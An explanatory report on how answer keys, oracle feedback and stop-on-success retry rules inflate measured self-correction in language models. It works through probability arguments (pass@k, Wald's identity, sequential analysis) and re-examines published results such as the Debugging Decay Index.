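# How oracle feedback and stop-on-success rules inflate measured self-correction

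## What does it mean for a language model to correct itself?

Self-correction is a family of methods in which a large language model, a program that generates text in response to a prompt, produces an answer and then revises it without being retrained. The idea drew wide interest in 2023, when several research groups reported that models scored higher on tests of mathematics, question answering and programming after revising their answers.

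The term "self-correction" covers several different arrangements. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model that writes an answer, a critic that examines it, and a refiner that repairs it. One model can fill all three roles, but the critic can also be something outside the model, such as a search engine or a program that runs code and reports the errors. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues) counts both arrangements as self-correction, though it notes that the strict use of the term covers only models that refine their own responses by themselves. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a version of that strict sense, in which the model gets no outside information and decides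 for itself whether to keep or change its answer. Huang and colleagues wanted a separate term because they had traced the gains in two earlier studies to the use of answer keys.

### One loop on one problem

Huang and colleagues print a complete run of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on a problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In the problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest for her party, because a quarter of the guests won't show up. She has invited 16 friends, and gift bags cost 2 dollars each. The correct answer for her total spending is 24 dollars, since she needs 16 × 0.75 = 12 bags.

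In its first answer, the model subtracted the absent friends twice. It took the 4 absentees from 16 to get 12, then multiplied 12 by 0.75 to get 9 bags, which would cost 18 dollars. The experimenters then prompted it to review this answer and find problems with it. The model replied that it had made a mistake and that the correct calculation was 16 × 3/4 = 12 bags, or 24 dollars. When a final prompt asked for an improved answer based on those problems, the model repeated 24 dollars, and the loop stopped.

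In its critique, the model wrote that it had been wrong to state that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, but the problem states this. The critique doesn't mention the actual error, which was applying the discount twice. The model reached the right answer because it redid the calculation correctly. A reader who saw only the final answer couldn't tell whether the critique had fixed an error or the second attempt had just gone better.

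### Why a second go can differ from the first

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random by those probabilities. An early draw can change the final answer. Once the text has subtracted four absent friends, it will probably reach 18 dollars, but the same model would have reached 24 if the draw had led straight to 16 × 0.75. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Even then, a request for revision can change the answer, because the prompt now includes the earlier answer and the critique.

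A model has some chance of solving a given problem in a single attempt, and that chance varies widely between problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports chances of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 on three programming problems for one version of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. A model with a chance of 0.17 fails most single attempts, but it will usually succeed at least once in ten attempts.

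A change from a wrong answer to a right one is weak evidence of correction, because generating the answer again can produce the same change. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on multiple-choice mathematics questions, comparing reconsidering an answer without outside information to simply generating it again. For four of the models, the difference was not statistically significant. For the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reconsidering did slightly worse.

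### Where an oracle can enter the loop

In this literature, an oracle is anything that can determine whether an answer is correct and feeds that information into the correction loop. It is usually the answer key or the same tests that later decide the score. An oracle can have an effect without revealing the answer, and it can enter the process at three points.

The test software can use the answer key to select which problems get a retry. It compares every first answer with the key and sends back only the wrong ones, so the model gets to revise its answer of 18 dollars to the problem about Christina but never revises a correct answer. Kamoi and colleagues object to this practice in RCI, a prompting method from 2023, because it hides every case in which the model would have changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

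Researchers can also use the answer key to tell the model that it was wrong. In one experiment, Tao and colleagues put the sentence "Your previous answer is incorrect" before the request for revision, or the opposite sentence when the answer was right. This gives the model one bit of information that a user with a real question would rarely have. Reflexion, another method from 2023, bases its feedback on whether the model's answer exactly matches the key.

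Finally, it can end the loop. Under a stop-on-success rule, the software checks the answer after each round and stops as soon as the answer is correct. Suppose the model would have changed its answer from 18 dollars to the correct 24, and then to 20 after another review. The software stops at 24 and records that as the final answer, before the model can change it to 20.

One check can do several of these things at once. When Huang and colleagues reproduced the earlier results, they used the correct label to decide when to stop. They applied this rule to the first answer too, so it also determined which problems got a retry. For the intrinsic version, they removed the labels, so the model had to decide whether to keep an answer, and they scored its final answer.

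### Four outcomes and two rates

After a revision, each problem falls into one of four cells. The bottom-right example is an invented variation on the gift-bag problem. The other examples come from GPT-3.5 runs that Huang and colleagues print.

| | Revised answer right | Revised answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right** | Right to right: a total of 260 sheep, still 260 after review | Right to wrong: a yogurt bill of 75 dollars, "corrected" to 37.50 |
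| **First answer wrong** | Wrong to right: gift bags, from 18 dollars to 24 | Wrong to wrong: gift bags, 18 dollars kept or changed to another wrong figure |

Each row yields a rate. The retention rate is the share of initially correct answers that remain correct after revision, and the repair rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, define the same two quantities under the names confidence level and critique score, and show that together with the starting accuracy they fix the final one:

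accuracy after = accuracy before × retention rate + (1 − accuracy before) × repair rate

Their results for GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K illustrate this. The model started at 93.6 percent accuracy, kept 96.8 percent of its correct answers and repaired 23.9 percent of its wrong ones. It had far more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, so repairs added about 1.5 points while spoiled answers subtracted about 3.0, and accuracy fell to 92.1 percent. If an oracle had kept the correct answers out of the loop, retention would have been 100 percent, so accuracy could not have fallen, and the same repairs would have raised it to about 95.1 percent.

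A rise in accuracy can also hide the loss of most initially correct answers. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports all four cells for models revising without an oracle. Intrinsic self-correction worked well on satisfiability problems, in which the model must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, and whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, spoiled none of its correct answers and repaired about 74 percent of its wrong ones, raising its accuracy from 75.6 to 93.6 percent. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, the same model's accuracy rose from 11.0 to 13.5 percent, a gain that was not statistically significant. There it kept only 23 percent of its initially correct answers and repaired 12 percent of the others, which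 seems closer to answering afresh than to correcting.

### Three jobs, and what the signal takes over

To correct itself, a model must detect wrong answers, leave correct ones alone, and produce something better. Tao and colleagues take the distinction between detecting and correcting errors from the psychology of human revision. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) adds the ability to locate the faulty step, and finds that the rates of detecting and fixing errors can differ widely. For example, on harder GSM8K problems, the older model GPT-3.5 identified 81.5 percent of its wrong solutions as wrong but fixed only 26.8 percent when asked to check them. Claude 3 Haiku, also an older model, identified 10.1 percent and fixed 29.1 percent.

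Li's detection figures also show why leaving correct answers alone should be listed as a separate ability. Li tested the models only on wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100 percent. In real use, such a model would put every correct answer at risk. It is also hard to improve either ability, repairing wrong answers or keeping correct ones, without weakening the other. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, a prompt that encouraged it to look for errors, its average repair rate over three tests rose from 29.3 to 48.7 percent, but its retention rate fell from 90.9 to 67.8 percent. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered the repair rate and raised the retention rate.

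In this report, guided search means reaching a correct answer through repeated attempts that an outside signal filters or steers. The signal detects wrong answers and keeps correct ones from being changed. The model only has to produce a better answer, which it may do by luck given enough attempts. On the gift-bag problem, the signal could reject 18 dollars and each later wrong answer, and the search would stop when the model produced 24, even if the model never critiqued an answer.

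Li, Wu and Boulet (2026), in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, tested one method with and without an answer key, which shows how much the key contributes. The method gives GPT-3.5 notes on past mistakes and has it write a new answer from scratch whenever a check marks the old one as incorrect. On a difficult set of arithmetic problems, checking against the answer key kept 100 percent of the correct answers, since these were never regenerated, and repaired 46.6 percent of the wrong ones. When the model did its own checking with the help of the notes, it kept 95.5 percent and repaired 38.6 percent. It mistakenly flagged some correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones, and it did not retry wrong answers that passed its check.

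Telling a model that its answer is correct preserves correct answers nearly as well as stopping it from revising them. Tao and colleagues told models when their answers were correct but left them free to change those answers, and the models kept between 97 and 99.9 percent of them.

A model deployed without an answer key must find its own errors, fix them, and leave its correct answers unchanged. A test that uses the key to find errors and protect correct answers is therefore poor evidence of how that model will perform.

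Researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct, to judge how much gain repeated attempts could produce by themselves. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating a larger batch of answers to each problem, 200 in their case, counting the correct ones, and calculating how often a random choice of k answers from the batch would include at least one correct answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula assumes independent attempts. Successive revisions are not independent, because the model can see its earlier answers, so pass@k is a repeated-guessing baseline to compare revision against, not a measure of revision itself.

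Pass@k also relies on an oracle. Chen and colleagues point out that it amounts to letting someone who already knows the tests pick the best of the k answers. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7 percent of their programming problems with one attempt each. With a hundred attempts per problem and the tests to pick out a program that worked, it solved 77.5 percent. When the researchers instead chose the program to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5 percent.

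## How much improvement does stopping at the first correct answer create?

A stop-on-success rule raises a model's score even if the model can't correct itself. Suppose each retry is blind resampling, meaning the software asks the original question again and the model answers without seeing its previous answers. Any gain then comes from the rule, and a short calculation gives its size.

### Two flows that cancel

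Let p be the model's chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. This chance differs between problems but stays the same across attempts. Expected accuracy on the first attempt is the mean of p over all problems.

Suppose the model attempts every problem a second time and the second answer replaces the first. A problem moves from right to wrong if the first attempt succeeds and the second fails, which has probability p(1 − p). It moves from wrong to right with the same probability, (1 − p)p, so expected accuracy stays the same, though many individual answers may change.

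When an oracle sends back only the wrong answers, the model can't replace a correct answer with a wrong one. One retry then raises expected accuracy by the mean of p(1 − p) across problems, where p is the model's chance of solving a given problem on each independent attempt. If the software keeps retrying until the model succeeds or has used k attempts, a problem stays unsolved only when all k attempts fail, which has probability (1 − p)^k. Expected accuracy is therefore the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k.

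A model attempts 100 problems, with a 90 percent chance of solving each of 50 easy ones and a 10 percent chance of solving each of 50 hard ones. On its first attempt it solves 45 easy problems and 5 hard ones on average, or 50 percent. If it redoes all 100, it gets nine problems wrong that it had right and nine right that it had wrong, with each nine split evenly between easy and hard. Accuracy stays at 50 percent however often it does this. Under a stop-on-success rule, the model retries only the problems it got wrong, so it gains nine correct answers without losing any, and accuracy rises to 59 percent. A second retry raises it to 63.5 percent, with nearly all of the further gain coming from hard problems.

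When the model in this example redoes every problem, it keeps 41 of its 50 correct answers, a retention rate of 82 percent, and repairs 9 of its 50 wrong ones, a repair rate of 18 percent. It achieves these rates even though it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because most of its correct answers are to easy problems, which it would probably solve again anyway.

Over many rounds, the oracle makes a larger difference. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, applied the two-rate formula from their 2024 paper round after round, on the assumption that both rates stay constant. Accuracy then approaches a fixed value, whatever it was at the start:

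final accuracy = repair rate / (1 − retention rate + repair rate)

For the blind resampler above, the formula gives 0.18 / 0.36, or 50 percent. For GPT-4 Turbo's two rates on GSM8K, it gives about 88 percent, which is below the model's starting accuracy of 93.6 percent. An oracle keeps the retention rate at 100 percent, so the formula gives 100 percent for any model that corrects any wrong answers. Yang and colleagues simulated an oracle by stopping work on each problem at the first correct answer, and Llama 3 8B exceeded the limit calculated from its two rates without the oracle.

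Assuming constant rates when problems differ in difficulty can make the baseline too high, which would be unfair to a method that does correct errors. In the example of 50 easy and 50 hard problems, the repair rate falls from 18 percent on the first retry to 11 percent on the second, because the easy problems leave the loop early. A constant rate of 18 percent would predict an accuracy of 66.4 percent after two retries and 91.6 percent after nine, but the correct figures are 63.5 and 82.6 percent.

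### Which problems inflate the score most

The first-attempt score doesn't determine the gain. Here are three sets of problems on which a blind resampler starts at 50 percent and then retries under a stop-on-success rule:

| Chance of success per attempt | First attempt | One retry | Two retries | Nine retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every problem | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 on half, 0.1 on half | 50% | 59% | 63.5% | 82.6% |
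| 1 on half, 0 on half | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A single retry helps most at p = 0.5, where it adds 25 points. It does little for problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. On the three Codex problems with success chances of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, one retry would add 9, 14 and 0.5 points. With more attempts, the largest gains shift to harder problems. With ten attempts, the gain is largest near p = 0.23, and the success rate on the problem with a chance of 0.17 rises from 17 to about 84 percent.

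*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the term "prediction noise" for the variation that comes from generating different answers to the same question with the same model. When answers are either right or wrong, the variance of this noise on one problem is p(1 − p), so the average variance across problems equals the gain from one oracle-gated retry. An experimenter can measure this gain without writing a revision prompt, by running the test twice with different random seeds and counting the problems that the model got wrong the first time and right the second.

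Temperature matters for the same reason. At temperature zero, p is close to 0 or 1 on every problem, so blind resampling gains almost nothing. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a 679-million-parameter Codex model was 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with a hundred.

### Guessing among the options that remain

So far we have assumed that the model makes no use of its failed attempt when it retries. On a multiple-choice question, though, telling the model that its answer was wrong also rules out one option.

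Huang and colleagues estimated what this is worth in the first version of their paper, from October 2023. On CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, they still let the answer key decide when to stop, but replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the remaining options. If x is the accuracy before the k-th retry, the expected accuracy after it is

x + (1 − x) / (5 − k)

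because 5 − k options remain and one of them is right. (The paper's text counts the first answer as round 0, which would make k one lower, but its printed results fit the numbering used here.)

GPT-3.5 answered 75.8 percent of the questions correctly at first. One random retry adds 24.2 / 4 = 6.05 points, bringing the score to 81.85 percent. The next adds 18.15 / 3, also 6.05 points, for 87.9 percent. Each later retry adds the same amount, and the score reaches 100 percent after the fourth because every option has been tried.

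GPT-3.5's own revisions raised its accuracy to 89.7 percent after two rounds, an apparent gain of 13.9 points. Random guessing matches 12.1 of those points. On the 1,221 test questions, GPT-3.5 corrected about 170 of its 295 or so wrong answers, while random guessing would correct 148 on average. The model's advantage is probably real but small. GPT-4 did worse than random guessing. Its accuracy rose from 82.0 to 85.5 percent, compared with 91.0 percent for random guessing. Huang and colleagues tested it on only 200 questions, but the gap is still too wide to attribute to luck, since GPT-4 corrected 7 of its 36 wrong answers and random guessing would correct 18 on average.

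This comparison somewhat favors the guesser, which never repeats an answer. The models were asked to find problems with their answer and could keep it or return to it later. GPT-4's result may mean that it often kept its first answer. The baseline is still a good estimate of how much the answer key can help on such a test. Tao and colleagues use the same baseline for four-option questions, where guessing among the other three options corrects a third of the wrong answers, and the weaker models in their study fell well below it.

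### Why open-ended answers leak less

Telling a model that its answer is wrong reveals less when there are more possible answers. On a true-or-false question, it reveals the correct answer. If the model has a 0.7 chance of being right, retrying its wrong answers without telling it they were wrong adds 21 percentage points, while telling it lets it switch answers and gain all 30. On a five-option question, ruling out one wrong answer raises the chance of a correct random guess from one in five to one in four. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the chance rises from one in 1,000 to one in 999.

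In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) object that a model can pass multiple-choice tests of self-correction just by not repeating an answer, since a question with n options takes at most n different guesses. Stechly et al. instead chose puzzles with so many candidate solutions that ruling out a few would not make the problem trivial.

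Open-ended questions have the same problem, because a model may be likely to give only a few of the answers the format allows. If it almost always answers either 18 or 24 dollars to the gift-bag problem, telling it that 18 is wrong leaves one likely answer, just as on a true-or-false question. Even when the feedback doesn't help the model choose its next answer, the stop-on-success rule still raises measured accuracy by the mean of p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly. Huang and colleagues concede that GSM8K may have no equivalent of their random baseline, but note that a program producing random numbers would also reach the right answer eventually.

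Experiments with bare notices show roughly the expected pattern. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, told small models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that their previous answer was incorrect and asked for the answer again. When the models judged whether a sentence about sports was plausible, a task with two possible answers, the notice added an average of 4.8 points across eight models. On GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, it added 1.0 point across the six models tested. The tests also differ in difficulty, so the number of options may not explain the whole gap. The gain also varies by model. On five-option logic questions from the law school admission test, two models gained nothing and a third gained 13.9 points.

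*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger example. A model writes its reasoning as separate steps. When an oracle marks the final answer wrong, the model names the first faulty step and starts again from just before it. The loop ends when the oracle accepts an answer or the iterations run out.

With this method, Llama 3.2 3B improved from 22 to 63 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, but only from 5 to 12 percent on AIME. All eight models in the study gained more points on GPQA than on AIME. I calculated the average gains from the published scores as 26 points on GPQA and 11 on AIME.

 

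Besides having a wider range of possible answers, AIME is harder for most of these models, which lowers p. But 63 percent is less impressive than it looks, because Llama started slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and the loop ran for about nine iterations on average on problems that needed more than one correction. A guesser that picked one of the four options at random each time, with no memory of earlier picks, would pass 90 percent within eight retries. Samanta and colleagues leave open whether their method corrects errors or succeeds through a structured form of resampling.

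### Measuring the baseline with fresh attempts

For blind resampling, the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k is pass@k. Nobody knows p exactly, so an experimenter has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. Making k attempts per problem and checking whether any succeeded gives the right value on average, but the result varies a lot from run to run. Drawing batches from a larger set of attempts, as Chen and colleagues do, reduces that variation. With n attempts per problem, c of them correct, their formula is

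pass@k = mean over problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k attempts that contain no correct answer.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem and one is correct. Six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.4. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)^2 gives only 0.36, because that calculation treats each attempt as if it were put back before the next is drawn, and so can count the same failure twice. Chen and colleagues show that this method consistently underestimates pass@k, and that some of the gap remains even when the total number of attempts is more than five times k. Their own formula, which counts the possible groups of k attempts as above, is right on average because the attempts in each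 group are independent and all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, where p is the true success rate. In studies of self-correction, a baseline that is too low makes a revision method look better than it is.

Because the model sees its earlier answers, k attempts in one conversation can do better or worse than pass@k. If a model has an even chance of being right on each true-or-false question, two independent attempts per question would solve 75 percent of them. A model that always repeated its first answer would stay at 50 percent, and one that always switched after a failure would reach 100 percent.

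Real models repeat themselves. In experiments by Samanta and colleagues, 31 percent of consecutive attempts gave the same answer, and 45 percent did in a variant without separate reasoning steps. Repetition alone doesn't prove that one attempt influenced the next, because a model prone to a particular wrong answer would repeat it even if its attempts were independent. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tests for this influence more directly, using small models that write programs. Some retries showed the model its failed program with placebo feedback, while others resampled without showing it either one. After eight rounds, the share of problems solved was lower with the failed program shown than with blind resampling, by 6.1 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.9 points at 3 billion.

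## What does sequential analysis say about attempts that stop at a success?

Sequential analysis is the branch of statistics for experiments whose length depends on their results. Abraham Wald developed it during the Second World War, with colleagues in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, to make industrial quality control more efficient. An inspector who tests items from a batch one at a time can stop as soon as the results are clear, instead of testing a fixed number. However, formulas that assume a fixed number of tests can give wrong answers when the results decide how many there are. Letting a model retry a problem until it succeeds is an experiment of this kind, because the result of each attempt decides whether there is another.

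### Wald's identity

A stopping time is a rule that uses only the results so far to decide when to end a series of trials. For example, "stop at the first correct answer, or after three attempts" is a stopping time, but "stop just before the next wrong answer" isn't, because it depends on an attempt that hasn't happened yet.

Suppose a model works on one problem by blind resampling, so that every attempt is independent and has the same chance p of success. An identity that goes back to Wald (1944), in *On cumulative sums of random variables*, then applies to any stopping time with a finite average length:

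expected number of successes = p × expected number of attempts

Whether the model makes a third attempt depends only on the first two, so if it does, that attempt's chance of success is still p. Each attempt the model makes therefore adds p to the expected number of successes. With p = 0.5 and at most three attempts, the model always makes a first attempt, makes a second attempt with probability 0.5, and makes a third attempt with probability 0.25, for an average of 1.75 attempts. It succeeds 0.875 times on average, which is half of 1.75.

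The identity fails if the rule can look ahead. *Wald for non-stopping times* (Holroyd, Peres and Steif, 2014) gives a small example, which can be adapted to a model with an even chance of success on each attempt. The software always counts the first attempt, but checks the second answer and counts it only if it is right. This gives an average of 1 success in 1.5 counted attempts, while the identity would give 0.75 successes. A researcher who runs five rounds of revision and reports the best one also uses a rule that looks ahead.

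### Why the score rises when the success rate doesn't

Wald's identity seems to conflict with the calculations in the previous section. It implies that no stopping time can change the number of successes per attempt, yet a stop-on-success rule with two retries raised a score from 50 to 87.5 percent.

Each attempt can be treated as a bet in which a gambler pays p, the probability of success, and receives 1 if the attempt succeeds. These bets are fair, so the gambler's running total is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next bet equals its current value. The optional stopping theorem implies that no rule for when to quit can produce an average profit or loss if the number of bets is limited.

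With p = 0.5 and at most three bets, a gambler who quits after the first win has four possible results:

| Result | Chance | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| Wins the first bet | 1/2 | +0.5 |
| Wins the second | 1/4 | 0 |
| Wins the third | 1/8 | −0.5 |
| Loses all three | 1/8 | −1.5 |

The average total is zero, as the theorem requires, but the gambler wins a bet in seven out of eight sessions. A benchmark score under a stop-on-success rule counts the sessions with a win, regardless of the stakes.

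Since the attempts end at the first success, no problem can have more than one. The chance of solving a problem is therefore the same as the expected number of successes, so by Wald's identity

chance of solving the problem = p × expected number of attempts

The success rate rises from 50 to 87.5 percent, but the average number of attempts rises by the same factor, from 1 to 1.75. The whole gain comes from extra attempts, which still succeed 50 percent of the time.

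A researcher who always made three attempts and counted any success would also get 87.5 percent. Compared with that design, the stopping rule saves attempts but doesn't raise the score. Because stopping at a success makes it the final answer, a paper can report the share of problems with at least one correct answer as "final-answer accuracy".

### Estimating p from attempts that stopped

If a model solves a problem on attempt N, then one attempt in N succeeded, and 1/N looks like a natural estimate of p. It is too high on average:

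mean of 1/N = −p ln(p) / (1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 0.1 the mean is 0.256, more than two and a half times the true value. For p = 0.5 it is 0.693. The bias comes from giving every series of attempts equal weight, however long it was. A lucky success on the first attempt counts as 100 percent, although it rests on one attempt, and a success on the twentieth counts as 5 percent. A limit on the number of attempts barely helps. With at most ten attempts, and unsolved problems counted as zero, the average at p = 0.1 is still 0.235.

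An unbiased estimate does exist, but it is a strange one. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Unbiased estimator* shows, the only unbiased estimate of p that uses N alone is 1 if the first attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. To see why, let T(N) be the estimate. For its average to equal p, the sum

T(1) + T(2)(1 − p) + T(3)(1 − p)² + …

must equal 1 for every value of p. That is possible only if T(1) is 1 and all the other terms are zero. The same result holds if the attempts also end at a fixed limit.

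For one problem, this estimate is nearly useless unless p is close to 0 or 1. Averaged over a whole test, it equals first-attempt accuracy. Retries that stop at the first success therefore can't give a better unbiased estimate of the model's single-attempt performance than first-attempt accuracy.

More successes per problem make a better estimate possible. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, considered someone who continues until r successes have occurred, and proved that

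(r − 1) / (N − 1)

is an unbiased estimate, where N is the total number of attempts and r is at least 2. The last attempt in such a series is always a success, because a success is what ends it, so the formula leaves it out of both counts. If a model's second success on a problem comes on attempt 12, the plain share is 2/12, or 16.7 percent, and Haldane's estimate is 1/11, or 9.1 percent.

A single estimate is still rough. Five successes (r) in 50 attempts (N) give an estimate of 8.2 percent with a standard error of 4.3 points, using Haldane's approximate variance, r(N − r) / (N²(N − 1)). The researcher also has to keep resampling problems that the model has already solved. Because the method requires independent attempts, it can help measure the blind-resampling baseline but doesn't apply to revisions that build on one another.

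### A falling curve with no loss of ability

So far p has belonged to one problem. When problems differ in difficulty, stopping also changes which problems are left. Here is what happens under blind resampling to the 50 easy problems (p = 0.9) and 50 hard ones (p = 0.1) from the previous section:

| Round | Unsolved at the start | Solved in the round | Round success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 easy, 50 hard | 50 | 50% |
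| 2 | 5 easy, 45 hard | 9 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.5 easy, 40.5 hard | 4.5 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.05 easy, 36.45 hard | 3.7 | 10% |

The round success rate is the share of still-unsolved problems that the model solves in a given round. It falls from 50 to 10 percent as the easy problems are solved and leave the loop, even though each problem's success probability p stays the same.

This rate can never rise under blind resampling, whatever the mix of problems. The expected share of problems unsolved after i rounds is M(i), the mean of (1 − p)^i. The failure rate in round i is M(i) / M(i − 1), which never decreases from one round to the next, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It stays level only if all the remaining problems are equally hard. A researcher should therefore expect a falling curve from a model whose earlier failures neither help nor hurt its later attempts.

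Selection also distorts the overall success rate. The model's single-attempt accuracy is 50 percent. After three rounds it has solved 63.5 percent of the problems on average, using 1.91 attempts per problem, so only 33 percent of its attempts succeeded. Wald's identity still holds for each kind of problem, with success rates of 90 percent on the easy ones and 10 percent on the hard ones, but the hard problems take up 71 percent of the attempts and so pull the pooled rate down. Averaging each problem's own share of successful attempts gives 56 percent, which is too high.

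### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, interpret a falling curve of this kind as a loss of ability. They tested 18 models on HumanEval, the 164 programming problems of Chen and colleagues. Each model wrote a program and then had up to five attempts at debugging it. Adnan and Kuhn calculated the success rate in each round and fitted an exponential curve:

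E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

Here t is the number of debugging attempts so far, E₀ is the starting success rate and λ measures how fast the rate falls. The curve fitted 13 of the 18 models with an R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. The paper concludes that most models "lose 60-80% of their debugging capability within just 2-3 attempts", and the journal version, *Measuring and mitigating debugging effectiveness decay in code language models* (2025), repeats this.

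By the same arithmetic, the blind resampler in the table loses 64 percent of its capability by the second round and 78 percent by the third.

The good fit doesn't rule out selection either. Suppose a model has a 0.8 chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving another 20. Blind resampling then solves 64, 35.6, 11, 2.5, 0.5 and 0.1 percent of the remaining problems in successive rounds. An exponential curve starting at 64 percent fits these rates with an R² of 0.98 and a λ of about 0.78. Adnan and Kuhn report a λ of 0.77 for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

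The curve's starting point is also a problem. In the pseudocode appended to *The Debugging Decay Index*, E₀ is the share of problems the model solves with its first program, before any debugging. The first drop on the curve therefore compares writing programs for all the problems with repairing programs for the ones the model failed.

Adnan and Kuhn took their measure from a program-writing system called PyCapsule. Adnan, Xu and Kuhn (2025), in *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation*, describe the measure as isolating what each attempt contributes. Dividing by the number of unsolved problems corrects for how many remain, but not for how hard they are. GPT-4's success rate approached zero by the third debugging attempt, while a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, continued to make repairs through the fifth. Adnan and colleagues themselves offer a selection explanation, suggesting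 that stronger models fix more errors early on, "leaving fewer tractable problems for later iterations."

PyCapsule's design also rules out growing conversation length as a cause of the fall. Models often do worse as a conversation grows, but each PyCapsule repair prompt contains only the problem, the latest program and the processed error message. The latest program could still get worse from round to round, so selection may not explain the whole fall.

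Selection also affects comparisons between models, because a model that fails more problems at first has more to repair. Adnan and Kuhn credit Phi-4-reasoning, a variant of Phi-4, with better debugging because it improved by 22 points over the five debugging attempts, while Phi-4 improved by 10. But the variant repaired 36 of its 67 initial failures, or 54 percent, while Phi-4 repaired 16 of 27, or 59 percent. Adnan and Kuhn suspect that the variant started low because its output was harder to parse. If so, some of its first failures may have been formatting problems that were easy to fix.

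Their second experiment is better evidence that something other than selection is going on. For nine models, they cleared the conversation partway through and had the model start again from the original problem. The total remained six attempts. They chose the restart point from the fitted curve, at a predicted fall of either 50 or 80 percent:

| Model | No restart | Restart at 50% | Restart at 80% |
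|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Mistral | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |

Across all nine models, accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 points with the earlier restart and 3.5 with the later one. Adnan and Kuhn give no error bars, but if the runs were independent, randomness in the generated programs would give the 4.0-point average a standard error of at most about 1.3 points, so the gain is probably real.

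Selection alone can't explain the gain from restarting, because restarts would have made no difference on average if a fresh program had the same chance of solving each remaining problem as another repair. The result suggests that the models did better on these problems when they couldn't see their failed programs. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* similarly found that showing small models their failed programs lowers the share of problems they solve.

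This gain still isn't evidence that debugging ability decays, because repairs that were worse than fresh attempts from the first round, and got no worse after that, would produce the same gain. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, and its earlier restart point came after a single debugging attempt, which leaves little time for decay. A test of decay would run the whole loop many times on each problem and check whether late repairs of that problem are less likely to succeed than early ones. Adnan and Kuhn also attribute the gains to the timing of the restarts, but they didn't test restarts at times chosen without the index, so a restart at any point might have worked as well.

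### Looking at the results until they are significant

Researchers can also follow a stop-on-success rule. Suppose a researcher tests a revision method on 50 problems, finds no significant gain, adds another 50 and checks again. Researchers usually call a gain significant if its p-value, the chance of a result at least that extreme if there is no real effect, is below 0.05. (The p-value is unrelated to the p above.) If there is no effect, a single check gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, and five evenly spaced checks give at least one false alarm about 14 percent of the time.

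Medical statisticians developed group-sequential boundaries for this problem because investigators often want to end a clinical trial early when the treatment is clearly working. Under Stuart Pocock's 1977 boundary, a trial with five planned checks needs a p-value below 0.0158 at one of them to declare the treatment effective. This keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, but investigators have to fix the number of checks in advance. Alpha-spending functions later removed that requirement. None of these methods corrects the estimated effect size, which is typically too high in trials that stop early for a significant result.

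Anytime-valid methods let a researcher check the results after every problem and stop at any time. They turn the fair bets of the optional stopping theorem into a test. The researcher starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the hypothesis of no effect, at odds that would be fair if it were true. In that case, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, so reaching 20 is evidence against the hypothesis at the 5 percent level.

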